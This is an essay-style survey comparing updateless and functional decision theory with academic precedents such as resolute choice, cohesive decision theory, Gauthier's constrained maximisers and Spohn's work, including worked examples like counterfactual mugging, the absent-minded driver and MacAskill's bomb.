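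Readers looked for a more ordinary version of the case. One imagined a contest that sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize. When only two tickets are left and you are away, your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Several readers thought you would owe Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you will want Bob to do you favours in future, whereas you will never meet Omega again. Another reader found that the puzzle might not be new, since the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar one in 2007 and credited it to someone named Korff.

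### Dai's algorithm

In the summer of 2009, LessWrong readers were discussing a "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had not yet published. The programmer Wei Dai doubted it would appear soon, so he combined ideas from the forum with a few of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The result became known as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. It receives an input X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. The AI treats the physical world as a program that calls S at various points. The choice of Y makes a difference wherever the world calls S with input X or runs something logically equivalent to S, such as a predictor's model of it. For each possible output, S estimates how the world would run if S returned it, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

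Dai's program for counterfactual mugging swaps heads and tails, so Omega asks for the money on heads. The AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, which averages $5,050. If it refuses, it ends with $100 either way. The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's version. The AI has seen the coin land heads, but it still counts the tails branch because its output affects that branch through Omega's prediction.

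The word "updateless" can mislead, since the agent does use its evidence. In Dai's second example, an AI draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, it states the probability that the ball will be red, and it earns a score for accuracy. The best policy answers 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as a Bayesian would. A policy can prescribe different answers for different evidence, but the agent never sets the probability of the other branches to zero.

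Dai described a flaw in this design in February 2010. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the AI, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The AI gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. The 2009 version picks an output only for the input it has received, so it has to estimate what it would have done with the other one. If it assigns probability q to having taken $10 in that case, then taking $10 is worth 10q and taking $20 is worth 20(1 − q), so it takes the $10 whenever q is above 2/3.

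The corrected version chooses for both inputs at once and takes $20 either way. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over the possible histories E of the world. U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability the AI assigns to that history assuming the AI implements f. The AI finds the policy f with the highest value, looks up what f prescribes for its present input, and does it.

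Game theorists would call f a strategy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the word in 1944 for a plan that covers every situation a player might face. In most decision trees, it makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser whether it chooses a strategy at the start or decides at each step. If the agent remembers everything and nobody predicts or copies it, the strategy that is best at the start is still best at every later point the agent can reach. UDT's recommendations are unusual only where one of these conditions fails.

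Dai left two large problems open. The first is how S can estimate the consequences of its own output, which is a mathematical fact it hasn't worked out yet. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that could do this. The second is how to translate human preferences into preferences about how programs run.

### McClennen's resolute chooser

The philosopher Edward McClennen set out resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Resolute choice has two main requirements. First, an agent must rank the plans available in a decision tree exactly as it would rank the lotteries over outcomes they produce if it were choosing among those lotteries in a single choice. Second, the agent must keep that ranking as it moves through the tree, so it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. An agent that meets both requirements sometimes has to give up decision-tree separability, because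 what it should do at a point can depend on branches it can no longer reach.

If Omega announces the deal before the toss, a resolute agent that wants more money on average plans to pay, and then does. UDT also recommends paying, for largely the same reason, but resolute choice allows much that UDT rules out.

Resolute choice doesn't require expected utility. The person with Allais preferences who pays a penny to move the switch, then leaves it alone because that was the plan, is resolute but violates the independence axiom. McClennen wanted to allow for people like this, but UDT doesn't, because McAllister's formula ranks policies by expected utility.

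A resolute agent may not need a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one, permanently, for $10,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, yet he would much rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. His preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them. Quinn thought he should choose a reasonable stopping point and stick to it, as a resolute agent would. An algorithm that has to maximise a utility function can't represent his problem.

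UDT is more demanding than McClennen's theory in another respect. In Nesov's version of the mugging, you learn about the deal only after the coin has landed, so you never had a plan to be resolute about. A UDT agent still pays, because it always evaluates the choice from before the toss. Whether McClennen's agent pays depends on how one reads his book. Sylvester Kollin, who has written on both literatures, noted that resoluteness sometimes seems to mean an ability to make internal commitments and sometimes a sensitivity to the whole decision tree, including the parts behind the agent. An agent of the first kind has made no commitment and can keep the $100, while one of the second kind might evaluate the choice from before the toss and pay.

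### Meacham's cohesive rule

A closer match came out of a debate about binding, which means fixing one's later behaviour so firmly that no choice remains. In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she does better to eat any given piece, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every piece, she eats them all and has to leave. If she could bind herself to stop after a thousand, she could stay. The philosophers concluded that her way of deciding was sound and that the fault lay in her being unable to bind herself.

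Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argued that this defence should be rejected because of what it implies for other debates. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem could have got the million by binding themselves before the prediction, and the candidate in the dean's office could have saved his money by binding himself to refuse every offer. If a lack of binding excuses Eve, it seems to excuse them too.

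Meacham also described a rule, cohesive decision theory, under which agents do well without binding themselves. The agent calculates the expected utility of every complete strategy using the beliefs it had before it received any evidence. At each moment, it does what the best strategy prescribes for an agent with its present evidence, which is what it would have bound itself to do. The rule applies even if the agent never thought about the situation beforehand, so a cohesive agent can pay Omega in Nesov's version. The rule is less permissive than resolute choice because it ranks strategies by expected utility.

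This is very close to McAllister's formula. Meacham gave an evidential version, which treats a strategy as evidence about the world, and a causal version, which counts only what the strategy brings about. Neither includes Dai's other idea, that the agent is choosing the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. Suppose a copy of you in another building faces the same choice. On the causal version, your strategy has no effect on your copy's. On Dai's theory, both of you return whatever S returns, so you choose for both. (Spohn and Gauthier had other ways of reaching similar conclusions, and functional decision theory later made the algorithm central.)

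Meacham used the rule mainly as a counterexample to the claim that every decision rule leads to disaster for agents who can't bind themselves. He discussed its wider interest only in a footnote.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists found the same conflict in a problem that involves no predictor. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagined a man in a bar planning his drive home. Taking the second highway exit gets him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he misses both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

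Since he can't tell the exits apart, he has to treat them alike. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. Let α be his probability that it is the first. He reaches the first exit every time and the second on two-thirds of his trips, so if he keeps to his plan, α should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6. He recalculates the payoff from where he is:

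α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The best p is now (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α is 0.6. He planned to continue with probability 2/3, but now wants to continue with probability 1/3.

| Chance of continuing | Payoff as seen from the bar | Payoff as seen at an exit, with α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.6 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.8 |

Switching to 1/3 seems to gain him 0.2. But if he drives home every week and always makes this calculation, he averages 1.00 a trip instead of 1.33. Continuing only one time in three also raises α to 0.75, and the same formula then gives a continuation probability of 1/2. If he keeps revising, he settles at 4/9, where his beliefs and his choice agree. He then averages about 1.19 a trip, still less than under his original plan.

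Piccione and Rubinstein found this paradoxical because nothing had happened to justify a new decision. Ulysses changes his mind because the song changes what he wants, and other people change their plans because they learn something. The driver wants the same things he wanted in the bar, and he always knew he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein traced the conflict to two principles that both seem reasonable. The first is that someone who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless their information or preferences change. The second is that one should always maximise expected payoff given one's beliefs. Under the first principle, the driver should keep to 2/3, but under the second he should switch.

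They also mentioned a reading from the mathematician John Isbell in 1957, in which the decision maker could be an organisation whose agents act at different times, share the same interests and follow the same instructions. Isbell's organisation resembles Dai's algorithm, which runs in several places in the world and must return the same answer to the same input.

Aumann, Hart and Perry saw no paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, they argued that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but don't conflict. A driver at one exit controls only what he does there, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he continues with probability q at the other exit, then raising his chance of continuing at this one changes his expected payoff at a rate proportional to 4 − 6q, which is zero when q = 2/3. He then has no reason to depart from his plan, though no positive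 reason to keep to it either. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to this and other responses in the same year, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, and said their aim had been to expose weaknesses in the usual model of forgetful decision makers.

Dai knew this literature and discussed both papers in September 2009, a month after he introduced UDT, in a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He observed that under UDT the driver does what looked best from the bar, and asked why professional decision theorists had not recommended that. Aumann, Hart and Perry's answer is more complicated, and no choice satisfies it if the driver can't choose at random. Dai looked for explanations other than foolishness. He guessed that the simple answer may have seemed too obvious to publish, too alien for human beings, or wrong because it ignores the probability of being at the first exit.

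A reader of Dai's post worked out where the recalculation goes wrong. If the driver lets α change with p, his expected payoff at an exit becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which is highest at about 0.53. The numerator is twice the expected payoff calculated at the bar, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches. Dividing by that number favours plans that reach fewer exits, although he gets only one payoff per trip. The formula is a fair guide to bets offered separately at each exit, but a poor guide to planning the drive home.

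### Who had overlooked whom

In early 2024 Dai wrote on LessWrong that he found it curious that academics had neither adopted nor rediscovered any of his ideas, including UDT. He asked, "Clearly academia has some blind spots, but how big?"

Kollin thought the main reasons were that nobody had stated UDT rigorously or published a paper on it, and quoted the philosopher Hilary Greaves as saying it was unclear whether the forum theories were real competitors to the established ones. Kollin also doubted that updatelessness differed much from McClennen's and Meacham's ideas. Petersen, whose results on incomplete preferences drew on both literatures, asked instead why supporters of this very popular idea did not know about its academic analogues. These had existed since the early 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covered them in its introductory entry on dynamic choice. Petersen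 thought academics might well ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were.

Dai thought this was unfair. He replied that the parts of UDT had academic analogues, but that nobody seemed to have combined them in a single theory before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an academic paper on functional decision theory from MIRI. That paper cited Meacham and Spohn, who had both published after his 2009 post. He assumed its authors had searched the literature and would have told him if they had found something very similar to UDT.

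Kollin defended Petersen, saying that Dai's question had read as though academics were at fault for not taking up his ideas, and as though he had not considered that he might have reinvented something. Resolute choice even had its own section in the encyclopedia's entry, where a newcomer to the subject would look first. The entry first appeared in October 2007, almost two years before Dai's post, but has been revised since.

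Dai's defence works for UDT as a whole, which is a recombination, since none of the theories Kollin listed combined updatelessness with an agent that chooses the output of an algorithm. The defence is weaker for updatelessness alone. Dai soon agreed that cohesive decision theory looked equivalent to updateless versions of evidential and causal decision theory, and recalled that one of the papers on the absent-minded driver contained a similar idea that its authors hadn't liked. He can't have taken the idea from Meacham's article, which came out a year after his post, and he evidently didn't have McClennen in mind. Updatelessness therefore looks like a rederivation, though Dai had cited the economists' version within weeks.

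Kollin then asked why academics should care about this particular combination, given that decision theories differ in many other ways and most philosophers probably don't share LessWrong's intuitions. Kollin had also seen no good argument that paying Omega is rational. Dai replied that he wasn't sure whether he himself would pay, but was more confident that people should build AIs that do. He said forum members had been excited at first because UDT seemed to solve many problems at once, but had then found more and more problems with no clear solution. He had expected at least a few academics to go through the same excitement and puzzlement.

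Kollin thought forum discussions often conflated three questions that Thornley had separated: whether updatelessness is rational, whether we should build updateless machines, and whether advanced AIs will make themselves updateless. These questions can have different answers. McClennen and Meacham were writing about the first, and Dai seems most confident about the second.

### The case against resoluteness

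Kollin's impression was that most philosophers consider resolute choice irrational or incoherent, at least as a rule for choosing on the basis of one's preferences. Gustafsson's appeal to separability is one reason, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives another in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*.

Schwarz noticed that many of his students would take only one box even if both boxes were transparent. In that case, even evidential decision theorists take both. The students argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there. Schwarz agrees that someone who learns of the problem before the prediction is made should bind themselves to taking one box if they can. But he denies that such a person later decides to take one box. They carry out the plan as an automaton would, so their success doesn't show that anyone could rationally decide to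 do the same.

This creates a dilemma for the resolute Ulysses. If he has bound himself without a rope, he isn't choosing when he holds his course, and if he hasn't, nothing stops him from steering for the rocks. McClennen thought that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do, so he would deny that these are the only two possibilities.

You could bind yourself now to taking one box, in case you ever meet a predictor. Schwarz argues that we can't tell whether this disposition pays better than a disposition to take both without knowing more about the world. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon has worked out what you would do in Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in the demon's game, so people who would take both in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,001,000,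 and people who would take one leave with $1,000.

A reader of Nesov's post had raised a similar difficulty with "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If p is the chance that you will meet No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33 percent. Similarly, if the predictors in Schwarz's two games never make mistakes, one-boxing is the better policy as long as Newcomb's Revenge is at least slightly less likely than Newcomb's problem.

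UDT can accept these sums because it only recommends the policy that is best according to the agent's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. Someone who has met Omega has excellent evidence that Omega exists, but an updateless agent still has to weigh Omega, by its prior, against every other predictor it might have met. Nobody has a settled account of what such a prior should contain, or even of which mathematical truths it should take for granted.

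One of Schwarz's readers objected that the game with the vengeful demon is more far-fetched than the other, because people judge one another's characters all the time and reward those they trust. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another. Once we include those concerns in their utilities, fewer everyday situations resemble Newcomb's problem, and trustworthy people may not need a new decision theory.

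In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz also rejects the inference from doing well to being rational. Someone who sees $1,000,000 in one transparent box and $1,000 in the other gets $1,000 more by taking both. He considers that the rational choice, even though people who would make it rarely see the million. Some philosophers are more sympathetic to the forum's side. Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013) questioned the assumption in standard decision theory that an agent should privilege its perspective at the time of decision.

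Dai now thinks the critics have a point about humans. People seem to have what he calls indexical values, meaning they care about themselves in particular. Someone who has just seen the coin land tails cares about their own $100, and knowing they would have been rich on heads doesn't comfort them. UDT's utility function ranks whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent this concern. Dai says he built in that assumption without entirely meaning to, and that nobody knows how to remove it while keeping the advantages of updatelessness. He thinks indexical values are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI.

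### Updatelessness as a theory of commitment

In a more recent forum essay, one writer tries to end the dispute by giving up the word "rational". The writer suggests that LessWrong was studying what the essay calls commitment theory, rather than a rival decision theory. On this view, decision theorists ask which choices are rational, while commitment theorists ask how we should make our future selves act irrationally when that would benefit us.

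One of the essay's examples is a blackmailer who can predict you almost perfectly. He will release embarrassing information unless you pay him $100, but making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. Everybody agrees that, if you can, you should commit in advance to refusing. The essay generalises this into one "great commitment", a resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Someone who makes this commitment will behave almost exactly like an updateless agent, but doesn't have to claim that giving Omega $100 is rational.

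That concedes Schwarz's argument about binding but keeps the behaviour, and it moves the theory closer to academic work on dynamic choice. The writer cites McClennen and Bratman, and calls Meacham's rule the closest academic relative of functional decision theory.

The match with UDT isn't perfect, because a commitment can influence only predictions made after it. If Omega studied a causal theorist last year and she makes the commitment today, she has no reason to include Omega's prediction in it, whereas UDT would include it. The writer replies that nobody has yet predicted human beings in enough detail for this to matter. That is probably true, but it may not be true of a program whose earlier versions were saved.

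Dai objected to the retreat. He thought the meaning of "rational" was worth fighting over and mattered more than making UDT's recommendations easier to accept. The forum's work on decision theory had aimed at an account on which one should always do what is rational. Until someone had ruled out such an account, he didn't want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational. He also worried that the compromise would win more acceptance in the short run but leave people more confused later.

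The writer answered that it can help to agree on smaller claims first, and that the forum already separates the question of whether to reason causally or evidentially from the question of whether to be updateless. The writer also admitted to preferring LessWrong's original view and expected the new framing to fail eventually, because anyone who argues that paying Omega is the correct decision will have to address the branch in which the coin landed heads.

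## Functional decision theory and earlier theories of choosing a disposition

In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory, which he and Nate Soares replaced with functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017. Under both theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Philosophers had already defended theories with similar results. David Gauthier published his in 1986, Justin Fisher's was circulating by about 2002, and Wolfgang Spohn's dates from 2003.

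### A prisoner's dilemma with a twin

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) introduces the theory with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect. They sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but both know that they reason in exactly the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

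A causal decision theorist defects, because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. Her twin is computing the same function, so she reasons that if it returns "cooperate", both will cooperate and she will get $1,000,000, and if it returns "defect", both will defect and she will get $1,000. She prefers the million, so she cooperates.

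Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent in Newcomb's problem and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, both will show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. The twins are connected in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, and they define FDT by putting it where causal decision theory has causal dependence:

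Causal: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a))

Functional: choose the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the value of the outcome, P the agent's beliefs, x what she has observed, and G a diagram with arrows showing what depends on what. The "do" operation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything further along the arrows. A causal theorist performs this operation on her physical act, which has no arrow to her twin. An FDT agent instead performs it on the output of her decision function, which has arrows to both her own act and her twin's.

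Evidential decision theorists also cooperate with a twin, since cooperating is evidence that the twin will too. They disagree with FDT when a correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist may refuse to smoke, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on any prediction or computation of her choice.

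Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that even a causal decision theorist should recognise a difference between the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. She would sign a contract binding her to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, but she would refuse one binding her not to smoke, because it would not improve her chances of survival.

### Blackmail

In the twin case, the agent knows nothing yet about what her twin has done. Blackmail is harder because the agent already knows she is being blackmailed when she chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares take their examples from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). In one, the agent receives a letter from a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret, costing them $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within a day. The blackmailer cannot stop the program once it is running, so she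 starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

Causal and evidential theorists both pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The FDT agent asks what would happen if her function returned "pay" or "refuse" whenever it received such a letter. If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would foresee this and send the letter, and she would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", the blackmailer would hardly ever send the letter.

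Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Refusing then costs $1,000,000 × e on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses whenever e is below 0.1 percent. At 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900. She refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the secret will come out. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011 percent, which must be a slip for 0.11 percent.)

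This is updatelessness again, and timeless decision theory did not have it. Its agents refused to pay in counterfactual mugging.

A second kind of blackmail separates FDT from evidential decision theory more cleanly than the lesion does. A predictor who never lies knows whether your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. She writes to you only if you have no termites and will send her $1,000, or if you have termites and won't. An evidential theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites. Causal theorists and FDT agents don't pay, because paying affects when the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

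### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked why a self-interested person should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them. He answered by judging dispositions before acts. On his test, a disposition is rational if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from their choices as they would with any other disposition (quoted in Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*). An act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

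Gauthier compared straightforward maximisers, who always do whatever benefits them most at the time, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and otherwise look after themselves. If everybody could see everybody else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better, because they could cooperate with one another and nobody could exploit them. Straightforward maximisers would do better if dispositions were completely hidden.

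Gauthier thought real people were somewhere in between, or "translucent". Let exploiting someone be worth 1 and being exploited 0. Mutual cooperation is worth c, and going without cooperation is worth n, where n is less than c. A fraction r of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for one of her own kind and gets exploited with probability q. In every other meeting, both people get n. The expected utilities are

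Constrained: n + rp(c − n) − (1 − r)qn

Straightforward: n + rq(1 − n)

Constraint therefore pays only if

p/q > (1 − n)/(c − n) + (1 − r)n/(r(c − n))

If c is 2/3, n is 1/3 and half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 3, so they must be more than three times as likely to recognise one another as to be fooled. If only a tenth are constrained maximisers, they must be more than eleven times as likely.

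In the blackmail example, as in Gauthier's argument, being disposed to forgo an immediate gain benefits you only if other people can read you accurately enough. In Gauthier's version, whether it benefits you also depends on how many people have this disposition and how many don't, a factor the FDT examples leave out.

LessWrong readers knew of this precedent. The forum post *Desirable dispositions and rational actions* names Gauthier as the academic defender of the view that one should act on whichever disposition benefits one most. The philosopher Derek Parfit held instead that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

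### Fisher's critical point and Spohn's decision node

Fisher tried to repair Gauthier's theory. In Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that would have been best to have at a "critical point". In Newcomb's problem, that point falls before the visit to the predictor, when a disposition to take one box can still lead the predictor to put the million in. Fisher thought intuitions about particular cases could not decide between his theory and causal decision theory. He proposed asking which theory better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

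Forum members discussed Fisher's theory while timeless decision theory was still their main proposal. One reader objected that the critical point comes too late if the predictor studied the universe before the agent was born. A defender answered that Fisher places it before the first events in the story, and accused Yudkowsky of the same misreading. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have known of Fisher's theory, but his 2017 paper with Soares does not cite it.

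Spohn's work is the closest precedent for functional decision theory. He accepted causal decision theory and argued that it recommends taking one box. Causal theorists usually draw a diagram with an arrow from your act to the payoff but none to the prediction. Spohn added a node for the decision that causes the act. If the predictor bases its prediction on whatever in you determines the decision, the decision causes both the act and the prediction. An agent who evaluates decisions by their effects will then decide on one box, without any backward causation.

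Muehlhauser listed what Spohn's theory has in common with Yudkowsky's. Both men used Pearl's diagrams, added a node for the agent's decision process, cut its links to earlier causes, and chose the value of that node with the highest expected utility. Spohn called it an intention node, and Yudkowsky called it a logical node. Spohn's work came about six years earlier, though Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky hadn't known of it. One LessWrong reader who later came across Spohn's paper was astounded never to have heard of him.

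Spohn's argument works only if the decision already exists before the prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that it does so only if thinking the problem over reveals a view you already had. But people sometimes reconsider a question and reach a quite different conclusion. Fisher's critical point is open to the same objection.

### What the function adds

Spohn's theory requires the decision to cause the prediction, and Fisher's requires the disposition to exist early enough to affect it. Functional decision theory (FDT) requires neither, because it treats the agent as choosing the output of a function, and a function has no location in time. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens who independently discover arithmetic and build calculators on different sides of the universe. Both calculators give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though they have no useful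 common cause. In the same way, an FDT agent would count herself as choosing for a distant copy.

In his formula, Gauthier treats r, the proportion of constrained maximisers, as fixed while you consider which disposition to have. But someone who follows FDT in a population of her copies would let r change with her decision. If she supposes that her decision function returns "cooperate", everyone cooperates, so she doesn't need to detect anyone's disposition.

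Even this had a partial precedent in a 1991 article in *Mind* by the philosopher John Leslie, which a reader of Schwarz's blog pointed out. Leslie argued that if you have a perfect clone in identical surroundings, then by killing a bird with a stone you ensure that your clone kills one too. He called this quasi-causation and applied it to Newcomb's problem. Leslie had the idea of acting through one's copies, but Yudkowsky and Soares built a general decision rule around it.

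The rule requires the agent to reason from what philosophers call counterpossibles, suppositions that could not be true. If FDT returns "cooperate" for some input, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so to consider defecting, the agent must suppose something as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling 7,337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason this way, and call this FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. In their examples, they draw the arrows in the graphs by hand instead of deriving them from such an account.

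Schwarz asked why FDT has an agent suppose something impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who cooperates, which is possible. That would bring FDT back close to Gauthier's and Fisher's theories, and a good predictor would still respond to her disposition. But her disposition has no influence on people who merely happen to reason as she does.

Schwarz's example of such a person is a father. Suppose you know that having a child would make you miserable, and that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. You would rather be miserable than never have existed. If FDT's output were "don't have children", you would probably not exist, so an FDT agent has the child. A disposition theorist stays childless and is happier, because she sees that nothing about her own character could have influenced her father. FDT agents are worse off here because of the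 same feature that helps them cooperate with their twins.

### The referee's report

Schwarz refereed the 2017 paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. After one round of revisions, he recommended another, but the editors rejected the paper. He thought it made a significant point but did not meet his other standards for a philosophy paper, which were to be clear, support its claims with coherent arguments, and place itself correctly in the existing literature.

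Schwarz wrote that FDT closely resembles Fisher's theory and the one in *Morals by Agreement*, and that Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned neither. In the public version of their paper, they do acknowledge that many people had explored similar ideas, and they list in one sentence Spohn, Meacham, Dai, a 1994 article by Gauthier and a 2006 book by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. But they don't explain how FDT differs from any of this work, which is what Schwarz had asked for.

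Schwarz also found that parts of the paper read as a special case of causal decision theory. Many causal theorists define the value of an act by what would happen if you performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares often appear to accept this definition and to disagree only about what would happen. They say that if you took one box, you would find a million in it. Schwarz replied that if the box in front of you is empty and you took it, you would have an empty box.

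This reading fails elsewhere in the paper. An FDT agent favors refusing the blackmailer because the letter would then never have come, so she would have nothing to refuse. She can't be asking what would happen if she refused, because it is trivially true that if she refused, she would refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about acts and write throughout about what would be true if FDT gave a certain output.

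That makes the missing account of impossible suppositions more serious, and he raised three problems with it:

- Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By the ordinary standards of mathematical proof, if FDT recommended two boxes then the closed box would be empty, and it would also contain a million, and a round square.
- An agent who supposes a falsehood about FDT while remaining certain of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a representation theorem by the philosopher James Joyce also covers FDT, but Joyce's theorem assumes coherence.
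- FDT's output is not an event at a particular time. If it were different for this problem, nobody can tell whether its outputs for other problems would stay the same.

Schwarz was also unconvinced that FDT agents do better, because once a letter has arrived, the agent who pays loses far less than one who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but they can't define fairness precisely. Their footnote describes a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a certain FDT agent would. That FDT agent always loses, even though the outcome depends only on what players do.

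Changing an agent's preferences can also make it cooperate. In Schwarz's version of the twin's dilemma, both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If each prisoner cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimize their total years. When her twin stays silent, that total is two if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. When her twin confesses, it is ten either way. A causal theorist with those preferences therefore stays silent. Similarly, a vengeful causal theorist doesn't get blackmailed.

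One commenter objected that with a perfect predictor, FDT agents never receive the letter, so the cases where they do badly are impossible. Schwarz answered that his predictors were only very reliable. He conceded that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he did not think average performance was the right test of a decision theory, and admitted that he could not prove this.

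### MacAskill's bomb

Another academic, the philosopher William MacAskill, publicly explained why he rejected the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his example, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted that you would take the right box, and you can see the bomb in the left.

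An FDT agent takes the left box. If her function returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too and there would be no bomb, so she would save $100. This choice has the higher expected value for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thought taking the left box was obviously wrong. He argued that any plausible decision theory must imply that you should take the better option when you know exactly what each one will lead to.

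The AI safety researcher Abram Demski replied that a problem should come with a description of how agents get into it, and that a theory should be judged by how well it does across all the ways things could have gone. Nearly everyone who would go left finds no bomb and keeps the $100. But in MacAskill's example, the agent has already found the bomb. This is the same disagreement as in counterfactual mugging, and the main difference is that the stakes are higher with the bomb.

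MacAskill's objections about algorithms are specific to FDT. Suppose that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and that a predictor bases her predictions on nationality. She can do better than chance without running anything like your decision procedure, so an FDT agent apparently takes both boxes. MacAskill thought most realistic predictors would be of this kind, so FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this.

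He also doubted that there is any fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The same physical machine either computes a sum and then reverses its sign, if the minus sign means there what it means here, or does exactly what our calculators do, if the sign has the opposite meaning there. Whether your predictor is computing your function may likewise depend on how someone chooses to read her notes. Demski answered that FDT was deliberately vague, as an umbrella term for several theories, and that its rivals have similar problems. The second point is probably true of evidential theories for computer programs, but a causal theorist can ignore whether two machines run the same algorithm.

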